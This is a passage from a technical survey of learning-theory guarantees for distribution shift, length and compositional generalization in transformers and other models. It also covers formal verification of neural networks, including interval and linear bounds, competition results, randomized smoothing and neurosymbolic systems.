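| Weighted-sum rules, one of them perfect | Normal distribution | d^(log(1/ε)) | d^(log(1/ε)) |
| Weighted-sum rules, none perfect | Normal or uniform | d^(1/ε²) | d^(1/ε⁴) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform | d^(log(s/ε)) | d^(log(s/ε)) |
| DNF formulas of size s, fixed ε | Uniform | d^(log² s) | d^(log² s) |
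| Monotone rules | Uniform | at least 2^d | at least 2^d |

With 20 attributes and an error level of 5%, the exponent log(1/ε) is about 3, which gives roughly 20³, or 8,000, steps. The exponent 1/ε² is 400, and no computer could carry out 20⁴⁰⁰ steps. A rule is monotone if changing an attribute from no to yes never turns a sound part into a faulty one. PAC learners for monotone rules need time exponential in only about √d at a fixed error level, so certifying a hypothesis on a new source can be much harder than learning it.

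All the algorithms in the table need training inputs with a convenient distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that some such assumption is necessary, given standard beliefs about hardness. If a method has to work for every training distribution, accepting or rejecting a whole source is as hard as refusing single inputs. This is because a learner that rejects a source has found a difference between old and new inputs, and it can combine many such differences to divide the inputs into regions. It can answer in regions where it accepts, and it refuses regions where nearly all the inputs are new. Its answers hardly matter in regions where nearly all are old. For weighted-sum rules, a learner can avoid this hardness if, before the new data arrive, it can request labels for inputs it chooses.

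*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient accept-or-reject algorithms for neural networks. The algorithms take polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further technical condition. For more general networks, the running time is exponential in k^1.5 · 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer, t is the number of layers and ε is the error level. With ten such units, three layers and an error level of 0.1, that is about 2¹²⁶⁵ steps, ignoring constants.

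### When no rule fits both sources

If no rule in the class is correct for both sources, the guarantee again depends on λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that no accept-or-reject learner can guarantee a risk below a constant multiple of λ. The standard guarantee is λ plus the lowest training error in the class. If the best hypothesis errs on 5% of cases and the source does not change, λ is 10% and the guarantee is 15%, three times the lowest possible risk.

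Stavropoulos removes the additional term by training for a different goal. The learned hypothesis must disagree with each candidate in the class on new inputs at most ε more often than that candidate errs on old data, where ε is a small allowance. The learner can check this without labels for the new inputs. The best joint hypothesis's error rate on new data and its rate of disagreement with the learned hypothesis then add up to at most λ + ε, so the guarantee in the example falls from 15% to 10% + ε.

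This framework cannot detect a change in the labels alone. When the customer tightens the limit from 4.5 to 4 mm, the new parts have the same measurements as the old ones, so the learner must accept the new source. Its old threshold then misclassifies about 5% of the parts. An inspector who applies the new limit to 59 randomly chosen parts has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors.

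## Guarantees for longer inputs and new combinations

A system sometimes receives inputs that could never have appeared in its training data. A program that learned addition from 15-digit numbers may have to add 20-digit ones, and a robot that has handled red cups and blue plates may have to pick up a blue cup. Such inputs had zero probability in training, so no finite factor limits how much more common they are in use.

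A guarantee is still possible if the hypothesis class is narrow enough that any two hypotheses that agree on all the training inputs also agree on every other input. The color rule and the shape rule for oranges and avocados violated this condition. Some classes of rules for strings satisfy it once the training strings are long enough, and some classes of rules for combinations satisfy it once the training data connect all the parts.

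### How long the training strings must be

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) consider a learner that receives the correct label for every string up to some length and outputs the simplest hypothesis that fits them all. They ask how large that length must be for the hypothesis to label strings of every length correctly. Gold's theory guarantees that a learner with labeled examples eventually succeeds, but it doesn't bound the length needed.

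The answer is the shortest length at which every two different hypotheses, up to the complexity of the true rule, disagree on some string. If the training strings are shorter, two of these hypotheses can fit all the labels, and any learner is wrong in one of the two cases. If they are long enough, the true rule is the only hypothesis of its complexity or less that fits, so the learner outputs it. No other learner can guarantee success with shorter strings. For finite automata, with complexity measured by the number of states, Chen and colleagues prove:

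If the true rule is a finite automaton with n states, the smallest automaton that fits all strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols is correct for strings of every length.

For n = 2, the limit is two symbols. Strings of at most one symbol are not enough, because the two-state automata for "an even number of a's" and "no a's" both accept the empty string and b but reject a. They first differ on aa. Automata with at most two states can recognize 26 different languages over the symbols a and b, and the seven strings of up to two symbols distinguish them all.

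We can show that 2n − 2 is enough by dividing the combined 2n states of two n-state automata into accepting and rejecting groups, then splitting these groups by what happens after one more symbol, after two, and so on. Each additional symbol either splits at least one group or changes nothing, and once it changes nothing, no later symbol will. Starting from two groups, at most 2n − 2 splits are possible before every state is alone. If the two starting states are still in the same group by then, no string can separate them.

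The number of strings is a bigger obstacle than their length. The device that locks after 20 b's in a row has 41 states, so the theorem requires all strings of up to 80 symbols, about 2.4 × 10²⁴ of them. The learner also needs an upper limit on the number of states to tell when it has seen enough strings.

### When no program can compute the length

A context-free grammar generates strings by repeatedly replacing symbols according to rules. For example, the rules "S becomes aSb" and "S becomes nothing" generate the empty string, ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. There are finitely many grammars of any given size, so strings up to some finite length are enough to tell apart any two that generate different sets of strings. But Chen and colleagues show that no program can compute this length, or even an upper limit on it, for every size.

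Suppose a program could compute this limit. We could then check whether two grammars generate the same language by computing the limit for the larger one and testing every string up to that length against both, which is a routine calculation. If the grammars agreed on all of these strings, they would agree on every string. This procedure would work for any two grammars, but logicians have proved that no algorithm can decide whether any two grammars generate the same language. The same argument and its converse hold for other classes, so a computable limit exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any two hypotheses in the class are equivalent.

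### Formal models of transformers

Most language models are transformers, networks whose "attention" steps combine information from earlier positions in a text. Theorists study transformers through C-RASP, a small programming language that counts how many earlier positions meet a condition and compares the counts. A C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's. It can also check whether brackets balance and are nested at most four deep. To do so, it checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets stays between zero and four throughout the string and is zero at the end.

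C-RASP is a good guide to what real transformers learn. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a fast test for whether C-RASP can express a language that a finite automaton recognizes. In its experiments, transformers stayed accurate on much longer strings if the language passed the test, but their accuracy collapsed beyond the training length if it failed. However, the underlying guarantee doesn't specify how long the training strings must be. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantee concerns an idealized learner that converges to one algorithm as the training strings get longer and longer.

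Chen and colleagues found computable limits on the required length for two restricted versions of C-RASP. The simpler version compares the number of 1s in a string with a fixed fraction of the string's length, plus a constant. If the whole numbers in this rule are at most T, the required length grows at most as T². The two-layer version also counts how often K such comparisons hold, and the required length grows at most as T raised to a multiple of K.

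Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) then proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no computable limit exists for C-RASP as a whole, even with two layers. Their proof represents equations as strings. For example, xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY represents 3 × 2 = 6 because it contains three x's, two y's and six z's. The capital letters let a program check the multiplication by counting. At each y, the z's so far must outnumber the Z's so far by exactly the number of x's, and at each Y, there must be equally many of both. Every block of z's is then as long as the block of x's, so the number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's.

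Yang and colleagues join such strings together to construct, for any polynomial equation, a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every equation. A computable length limit would give us such an algorithm, since we could run the program on every string up to the limit and see whether it differs from a program that rejects everything. The result doesn't contradict the earlier limit for two layers, because that limit applies to a version of C-RASP without constants such as the four in the bracket example.

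This applies to transformers that do not round numbers inside attention. If a transformer rounds every number to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, a computable limit exists, but it grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Yang and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable. With p bits, a one-layer transformer can recognize strings that contain at least 2ᵖ a's. For p = 16, this rule rejects every string shorter than 65,536 symbols, so a learner trained only on shorter strings can't distinguish it from a rule that rejects everything.

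### Fewer but longer examples

No one can train on every string up to such a length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove a bound for random samples, again for transformers that round every number. Given two such transformers, they construct an automaton that tracks whether the two have disagreed so far. This automaton never returns to a state it has left, so it can change state only a limited number of times, C. (For the same reason, no transformer of this kind can recognize "an even number of a's" at every length, since that requires switching back and forth.)

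The guaranteed error on longer strings is inversely proportional to the product of the number of examples and the probability that a random training string is long enough to cause C changes. With two equally likely symbols, each symbol causes a change with probability at least 1/2 until the automaton reaches a final state. If C is 10, a string of 10 symbols causes all the changes with probability at least 1/1,024, and a string of 20 symbols with probability at least 59%. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of examples that the bound requires by a factor of about 600. Longer strings reduce it little further, because the probability cannot exceed 100%.

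Henry and colleagues tested these predictions on ordinary transformers. In one task, the network had to detect whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared, for alphabets of 10, 12, 15 and 20 letters. They repeated each training run with ten random starting points. To test the trade-off between the length and number of training strings, they used test strings five times as long as those in training. Larger alphabets required longer training strings and more of them, and longer training strings often greatly reduced the number needed, as predicted. But the size of the trained network hardly mattered, although the bound gets worse for larger networks.

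The experiment only partly met the theorem's conditions. The researchers kept only runs that classified every training string correctly, as the theorem requires. But they used gradient training, which adjusts the weights step by step, while the theorem covers learners that pick any transformer that fits the data or draw weights at random until one set fits. They also used 32-bit numbers, for which the constants in the bound are too large to give a useful figure.

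### From idealized learners to gradient training

The impossibility proofs apply to gradient training too, because they rule out a computable limit for every learner, even one with complete data and unlimited computing time. The positive results don't automatically apply to gradient training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that finding the simplest hypothesis is computationally intractable in general, and nobody has shown that gradient training finds it. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) proves a guarantee for gradient training, but only for one-layer transformers and under simplifying assumptions about the data.

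In practice, models sometimes generalize to longer inputs only once the training inputs reach a critical length. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned addition from 15-digit numbers and could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones, and increasing the amount of training data beyond a certain point made little difference. No theorem covers this experiment, since the models learned from a sample of sums by gradient training. Other transformers trained on inputs of 40 symbols have generalized to 500, but Yang and colleagues report that performance always declines at some greater length.

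### Ten shapes and ten colors

New combinations of familiar parts are easier to analyze. Suppose a shop sells tiles in ten shapes and ten colors, and each tile's price is a charge for its shape plus a charge for its color. If a red circle costs $5, a red square $8 and a blue circle $7, a blue square must cost 8 + 7 − 5 = $10. A learner given the prices of all ten red tiles and all ten circles can compute every other price the same way. The red circle belongs to both groups, so 19 prices determine all 100.

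The learner needs at least 19 prices to work out the rest. There are 20 charges, but raising every shape charge by a dollar and lowering every color charge by a dollar leaves all the prices unchanged, so only 19 independent numbers remain. The choice of tiles also matters. Suppose the learner sees five of the shapes only in five of the colors, and the other five shapes only in the other five colors. Even if it sees all 50 of these tiles, it can't work out the price of any of the other 50. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks that learn additive relations. More training on the same facts should not settle a relation that those facts leave undetermined.

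A single interaction between shape and color breaks the guarantee. If blue squares have a $4 surcharge, they cost $14, but the 19 known prices still imply $10. Any unseen tile might have such a surcharge, so the learner has to see all 100 to be certain, just as it had to see every input when a rule could have one exception. If it knows that only blue squares can have a surcharge, it needs just one more price, that of a blue square.

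*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) studies kernel models, which make predictions from an input's similarity to the training examples. If the model's representation of the inputs reflects their parts, its output for an unseen pair of parts is always the sum of one term for each part, even when the correct output isn't. For example, a model trained on tile prices can learn a surcharge for combinations it has seen, but can't predict one for a new combination.

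### Parts that combine in a known way

Addition isn't the only way of combining parts that allows a guarantee. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a more general result, which also requires some smoothness and one starting point at which the model's parts are correct:

Suppose a model combines its parts in the same way as the true process, and the training data include every value of each part and show that value's full effect. If the model fits the training data exactly, it is correct for every combination of those values.

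The requirement to reveal the full effect matters when one part can hide another. If the pictures show two overlapping figures, every pixel of the figure behind must be visible in at least one training picture. If the two figures are always in nearly the same place, some of those pixels never appear, and the learner can't reconstruct them.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this by training a network to draw pictures of two figures from descriptions of each figure's position, shape, size and color. The 100,000 training pictures included every kind of figure, but in each picture at least one of the two was in one of a few standard forms. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always drawing the average picture.

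| Network and training data | Combinations like those in training | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, standard training set | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Separate parts, standard training set | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Separate parts, some positions missing | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The single network drew familiar combinations well but failed on new ones. The other network drew each figure separately and then overlaid them, and it did almost as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. When some horizontal positions were missing from the training data, it failed only at those positions. When the two figures were always too close together, its score on all combinations fell to 0.589.

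The successful run met the conditions on structure and coverage, but the network did not fit the training pictures exactly. Wiedemer and colleagues have no bound on how much a small training error can grow on new combinations. Their conditions are also stricter than necessary. A version that gave each figure adjustable transparency violated the requirement to reveal every part fully but scored 0.979 on all combinations.

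### Recognizing new combinations

Drawing a picture from a description is easier to analyze than recognizing what a picture shows. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for recognition. It assumes that the logarithm of an image's probability, given its attributes, is a sum of one term per attribute, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the image. One example uses photographs of water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. If the training data lack water birds on land, the calculation for tiles gives that group's terms by adding those for water birds on water to those for land birds on land, then subtracting those for land birds on water.

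The same arithmetic works with more attributes. If five attributes have 100 values each, and 100 counts as "sufficiently large", the theorem requires only about 38,000 randomly chosen combinations to cover all ten billion with 95% probability. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that their assumption gives no guarantee for combinations that adding and subtracting the training groups can't produce.

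In experiments, they removed one of the four groups of birds from the training data and measured accuracy on whichever group the classifier handled worst. Averaged over the choice of missing group, this accuracy was 43.0% with standard training and 78.7% with their method, which reached 86.0% when no group was missing. On a collection with up to 360 groups, the improvement was smaller, from 35.3% to 40.3%. The theorem requires exact probabilities for the training groups, which a finite sample can't provide, and it isn't known how closely photographs follow the additive assumption.

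### When a network has to discover the structure

These guarantees depend on someone building the right structure into the model, but an ordinary network might still develop it in training. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) shows that if a network represented an image as exactly the sum of a shape vector and a color vector, training a simple classifier on two combinations for each value would be enough for it to generalize to the rest. With ten shapes and ten colors, that is 20 pairs out of 100. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves that, for attributes with two values, standard gradient training of such a classifier succeeds if the vectors for different attributes are also at right angles.

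*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for compositional generalization, with a computer-checked proof. The model's computation has to follow the true structure of the task, and each component has to carry all the information it needs from the training data and no more. Whether a model meets this condition depends on the true structure, which the training data may not reveal.

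A learner that has to discover a task's structure can need many more examples than one that already knows it. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained a model to add numbers on a clock with 59 positions, which gives 59², or 3,481, pairs. A learner that knew the answer was a sum of two unknown effects on such a clock, one for each number, would need only 59 + 59 − 1 = 117 well-chosen pairs. The trained model needed about a quarter of all the pairs, roughly 870, before it could add the rest.

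## Proofs that cover every input in a region

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed formula, and a program can analyze the formula instead of sampling its behavior. If the analysis succeeds, it gives a certificate for that one network, whatever data the network learned from and whatever distribution its inputs have. The usual form is:

The network's output satisfies a stated condition for every input x in a box, where each number xᵢ in x lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ.

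For a factory's network, the box might contain every part that is 4 to 4.1 mm thick and weighs 10 to 12 grams, and the condition might be that "sound" scores higher than "faulty". For images, the box usually contains every version of one photograph in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set limit.

### Interval bounds

Many networks alternate between computing weighted sums and applying a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Interval bound propagation calculates a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network, one step at a time.

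Suppose x lies between 1 and 2, y lies between 0 and 1, and a tiny network computes

a = ReLU(x − y), b = ReLU(x + y − 2), output = 3 + a − 2b.

Since x − y lies between 0 and 2, so does a. Since x + y − 2 lies between −1 and 1, b lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 and at most 3 + 2 − 0 = 5. This proves that the output is positive for every input in the box. Computing these bounds takes about twice as much work as running the network once.

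The bound is valid but loose because it combines the lowest a with the highest b, which never occur together. When a is 0, x and y are both 1, so b is also 0. The lowest output is 2, but the method can't prove that the output always exceeds 1.5.

Interval bounds can be much wider than the true range of a network's outputs. If x lies between 0 and 1 and a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the output is always 0. Interval bounds give a range from −1 to 1 because they don't record that both terms come from the same x. In a deep network, this excess width builds up from layer to layer.

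### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation tracks how each number the network computes depends on the inputs by bounding it with linear formulas in x and y. If a ReLU's input can't be negative anywhere in the box, its output equals its input. In the subtraction example, both terms are therefore x, and the method computes their difference as x − x = 0.

If the ReLU's input z can be negative or positive, its graph has a bend, and the verifier encloses the graph between two straight lines. When z ranges from l to u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For b in the tiny network, z is x + y − 2 and ranges from −1 to 1, so b is at most (x + y − 1)/2. Since a is exactly x − y, the output is at least

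3 + (x − y) − (x + y − 1) = 4 − 2y.

This is never below 2, which is the true minimum, so the verifier can now prove that the output exceeds 1.5.

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN searches for the values of α that give the tightest bounds. It won the annual competition for verifiers in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

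### Splitting into cases

Linear bounds can fail too. Suppose x now ranges from −1 to 1, two units each compute ReLU(x), and the network subtracts one from the other. The upper line for each unit is (x + 1)/2, and the best lower line is x/2. The bounds on the difference are therefore −1/2 and 1/2, although the true difference is still 0. If the verifier treats negative and positive x separately, it gets a difference of exactly 0, because both units equal 0 in the first case and x in the second.

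Branch-and-bound automates this. The verifier computes linear bounds for the whole box. If they don't prove the condition, it picks a unit whose input can have either sign and considers the two signs as separate cases. It drops every case where the new bounds prove the condition and splits the others again. Once a case fixes the sign of every unit's input, the network is linear within that case, and linear programming can check it exactly. Verifiers also search for counterexamples, usually by repeatedly adjusting an input to bring the output closer to violating the condition.

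A network with 300 units could require 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases, so the method is practical only if the bounds settle most cases early. Some verifiers divide the input ranges instead. This works well for a network with five inputs, but halving every input range of a network that takes small photographs would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every network would also give fast algorithms for all NP-complete problems. Kaulen and colleagues describe test networks based on that work. Each network encodes an instance of 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets every condition in a list, such as "p or not q or r".

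Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, a unit that computes ReLU(q − p − r) gives 1 if the example condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it reaches 1 only if every condition holds. The second output has to exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. It can be the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, since each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

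The verifier has to prove that the first output never reaches 1 while the second is zero. Any counterexample solves the 3-SAT problem, and a proof shows that no solution exists. For a problem with 100 variables and 500 conditions, the network needs only 700 hidden units.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as problems grow, so it doesn't make every network hard to verify. Three of the seven tools in the 2025 competition solved all 100 of these test problems, which had up to 100 variables.

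### Which answers to trust

Verification with interval or linear bounds is sound, meaning it never proves a false property, but incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a true one. Adding branch-and-bound keeps it sound and, given unlimited time, makes it complete for ReLU networks.

Some tools give up soundness for speed. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. It gave wrong answers to 33 of the 100 test problems based on 3-SAT. For larger networks, NNV has a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. In 2025, NNV reported that 190 of 200 properties of photograph classifiers held, but alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of the properties NNV reported as holding had counterexamples.

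Tools that are meant to be sound can contain bugs. A 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 false properties whose counterexamples were deliberately hard to find. NeuralSAT approved 12 of them and CORA approved 18. Alpha-beta-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had designed the benchmark. The organizers' long-term goal is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

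Rounding causes a subtler problem. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. Many programming languages give 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A network adds up thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

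*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that year to the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to lie slightly outside the box. But a property can be true in the original box and false in a slightly larger one, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another refuted it with a counterexample the rules accepted. A counterexample now has to lie exactly inside the box. If its output violates the condition only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that proved the property.

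Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, so a correct proof may describe a slightly different function from the one the hardware computes. A verifier can fix this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

### How much verifiers can settle

The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first and found a proof or a counterexample for 2,575 of the 2,699 regular properties (95%). The share falls to 92% without the 1,080 properties of very small networks that classify sentences. The table shows Alpha-beta-CROWN's results on six benchmarks from both tracks.

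| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Properties settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

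The number of weights in a network doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but its benchmark has only 18 properties, and in some of them only one pixel can change. In those cases few units can change sign, so the verifier has few cases to split. In the transformer benchmark, every pixel can change by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard digital image, and the verifier has a limit of 100 seconds per property.

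These shares also depend on how each benchmark's designers chose the properties. The alpha-beta-CROWN team, which designed the transformer benchmark, left out images that simple linear bounds could already certify and images for which a search found a counterexample.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, including several that had been in the extended track. Alpha-beta-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of 3,373 properties, or 94%. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it settled 160 of 200, up from 129 a year earlier. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 properties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a minimal entry that uses linear bounds without splitting, shows how much branch-and-bound adds. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties of the collision-avoidance networks, while the three best tools proved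 all 139.

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, for example by including interval bounds in the quantity that training minimizes. Ladner and colleagues give results for six such networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right label for every allowed change to the image. On CIFAR-10, the best network was right on 83.5% of unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. For changes of up to 8/255, the highest certified accuracy was 35.5%, achieved by a network that was right on only 57.2% of unaltered images.

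The verifier sometimes ran out of time even on these networks. On a wider version of the first network, it certified 60.3% of the images and failed to settle another 14.3% within 1,000 seconds each. The true share is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%.

### Tighter bounds for transformers

Transformers are harder to verify largely because of their attention steps. An attention step gives each position in the input a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and averages the positions' values, weighted by these shares. The conversion, called softmax, makes each share proportional to e^s, where s is the score, so a change in one score affects every share.

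Suppose there are three positions with values 0, 1 and 2, and the verifier has only the bounds that e^s lies between 1 and 2 for each. The smallest possible share is 1/(1 + 2 + 2), or 20%. If the verifier bounds each share separately, its lower bound on the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. The average can't be that low, because the first position would need a share of 60%, and its share can't exceed 50%.

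*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) shows how to compute the exact minimum quickly. Increasing one position's e^s always pulls the average toward that position's value, so the minimum occurs when every score is at one end of its range. Positions with values below the minimum average should have their highest possible scores, and those above it their lowest. The verifier can therefore sort the positions by value, from lowest to highest, and try giving the highest scores to only the first 0, 1, 2 or 3 positions. These choices give averages of 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 1, so the minimum is 0.75. For 128 positions, there are 129 candidates to check instead of 2¹²⁸.

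Rezazadeh and Davoodi combined this method with linear bounds for the rest of the network. This raised the share of correctly classified images they could certify from 20.3% to 77.8% for a small model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with pixel changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. With all ten digits and a limit of 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. On one set of small attention blocks, the method certified 62.5% of cases and took less than a tenth of a second per case, while branch-and-bound certified 50.0% and took several minutes per case.

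They also prove that no sound method can give a better bound if it knows only the values and a separate range for each score. A better bound must use relationships between scores that separate ranges discard, such as two scores always rising together. Interval arithmetic loses the same kind of information when it subtracts ReLU(x) from itself. The experiments cover models with a single attention block, whereas large language models have dozens.

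### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing applies to much larger networks because it never looks inside them. It certifies a modified classifier, which adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and outputs the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved:

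If the original network gives the same answer on a share p > 1/2 of noisy copies of x, the smoothed classifier gives that answer for every input within distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) of x.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

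Moving the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all networks that give the answer on a share p of the original cloud, the share falls fastest for one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. That network's share falls to 1/2 when the center of the cloud reaches the boundary, a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away, so any network that starts with share p keeps its majority for every shorter shift.

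The verifier can't compute p exactly, so it estimates a lower bound on p from a sample, which makes the certificate statistical. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, then by the rule of three p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies and the same result, the radius is still only about 2.0. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but makes the images harder to recognize, which lowers p.

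Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images for a radius of 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% in 2022 by using a second network to remove the noise before classification. A radius of 0.5 allows a large change to one pixel but only a very small change to all of them at once. If the change is spread evenly over the image's 150,528 input values, each can change by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in a standard digital image.

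### Safety rules and stable pictures

The value of a proof depends on the box of inputs it covers and the condition it proves, as well as on the size of the network. The collision-avoidance benchmark has 45 networks that advise aircraft when to turn, based on the positions and movements of two aircraft. Under one rule, the network must not report that there is no conflict when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The box covers a range of such encounters, so a proof rules out a recognizable kind of dangerous mistake. Verifiers proved 139 of the benchmark's 186 properties and found inputs that violate the other 47.

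Some control benchmarks also include a model of how the system moves. In one, the box covers every state the system can be in, and the verifier must prove that a system that starts in a designated safe set never leaves it. In another, the verifier must prove that a controller steadies a small drone. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN proved this for 68 of 80 regions and found counterexamples in the other 12. But this benchmark uses a second neural network to approximate the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to the real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

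The collision-avoidance rules apply to one piece of advice at a time, so a series of acceptable turns could still end in a collision. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a companion competition that addresses this by verifying how a whole system containing a network behaves over time.

Image benchmarks rarely have a comparable rule, for the same reason that nobody has a specification for images of red lights. Their boxes instead surround chosen pictures, and the proofs establish robustness but not correctness. A benchmark on indoor scenes uses camera movements, which are a more natural kind of change, but they are as small as a hundredth of a millimeter. The sentence benchmark starts from a useful rule, such as recognizing when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Its boxes enclose the numerical codes of several rewordings of one question, but they may also contain codes that match no sentence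 and may miss other rewordings.

A new photograph will almost never fall inside a box that someone has already checked. To say anything about new photographs, we have to treat the test images as a random sample, which gives a guarantee that is still worst-case over small changes to a picture but only average-case over pictures. The CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.0% was tested on 10,000 images. If these are i.i.d. and nobody used them to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the network keeps the right label under every change of up to 2/255 for at least 64.8% of new images from the same source.

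## Systems that combine neural networks with logical rules

In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network turns the raw input into probabilities for symbols, and a logical layer uses rules to compute the probability of each answer. The rule "brake at a red light" is easy to write with symbols, but the network has to learn to recognize the light because nobody can write down which pixels make up a red light.

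Suppose a system adds two handwritten digits. Its neural network gives the first image a 90% probability of being a 3 and 10% of being an 8, and the second 80% of being a 2 and 20% of being a 7. For each possible sum, the logical layer adds up the probabilities of the digit pairs that produce it. The sum is 5 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, 10 with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%, and 15 with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.

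Proofs about the rules hold for the whole system only if the network gives them the right symbols. In a system that adds digits read from images, the rules of addition are exact, so correct digits always give a correct sum. If the system takes the most probable digit for each image and the network misreads 2% of digits, then by the union bound at most 4% of sums of two digits and 10% of sums of five digits are wrong. But this bound is an average over images. To guarantee the result for every image in a region, a proof has to track changes in the pixels through the network and the rules together.

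### Bounds through the network and the rules

Manginas and colleagues do this for the driving system described earlier, with one network for detection and another for choosing an action. Its rule always allows braking, but allows accelerating only if there is neither a red light nor a car in front. The probability that the system obeys the rule is

brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front),

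where each name stands for the probability of that symbol. If these are 70%, 30%, 60% and 80%, the result is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 72.4%.

A compiler can turn any such set of logical rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications. Neural networks also consist of arithmetic, so Manginas and colleagues attach the circuit to the networks' outputs and run a standard verifier, which uses interval bounds, on the combined formula. The verifier certifies an image if the probability of obeying the rule stays above 50% for every allowed change to the pixels.

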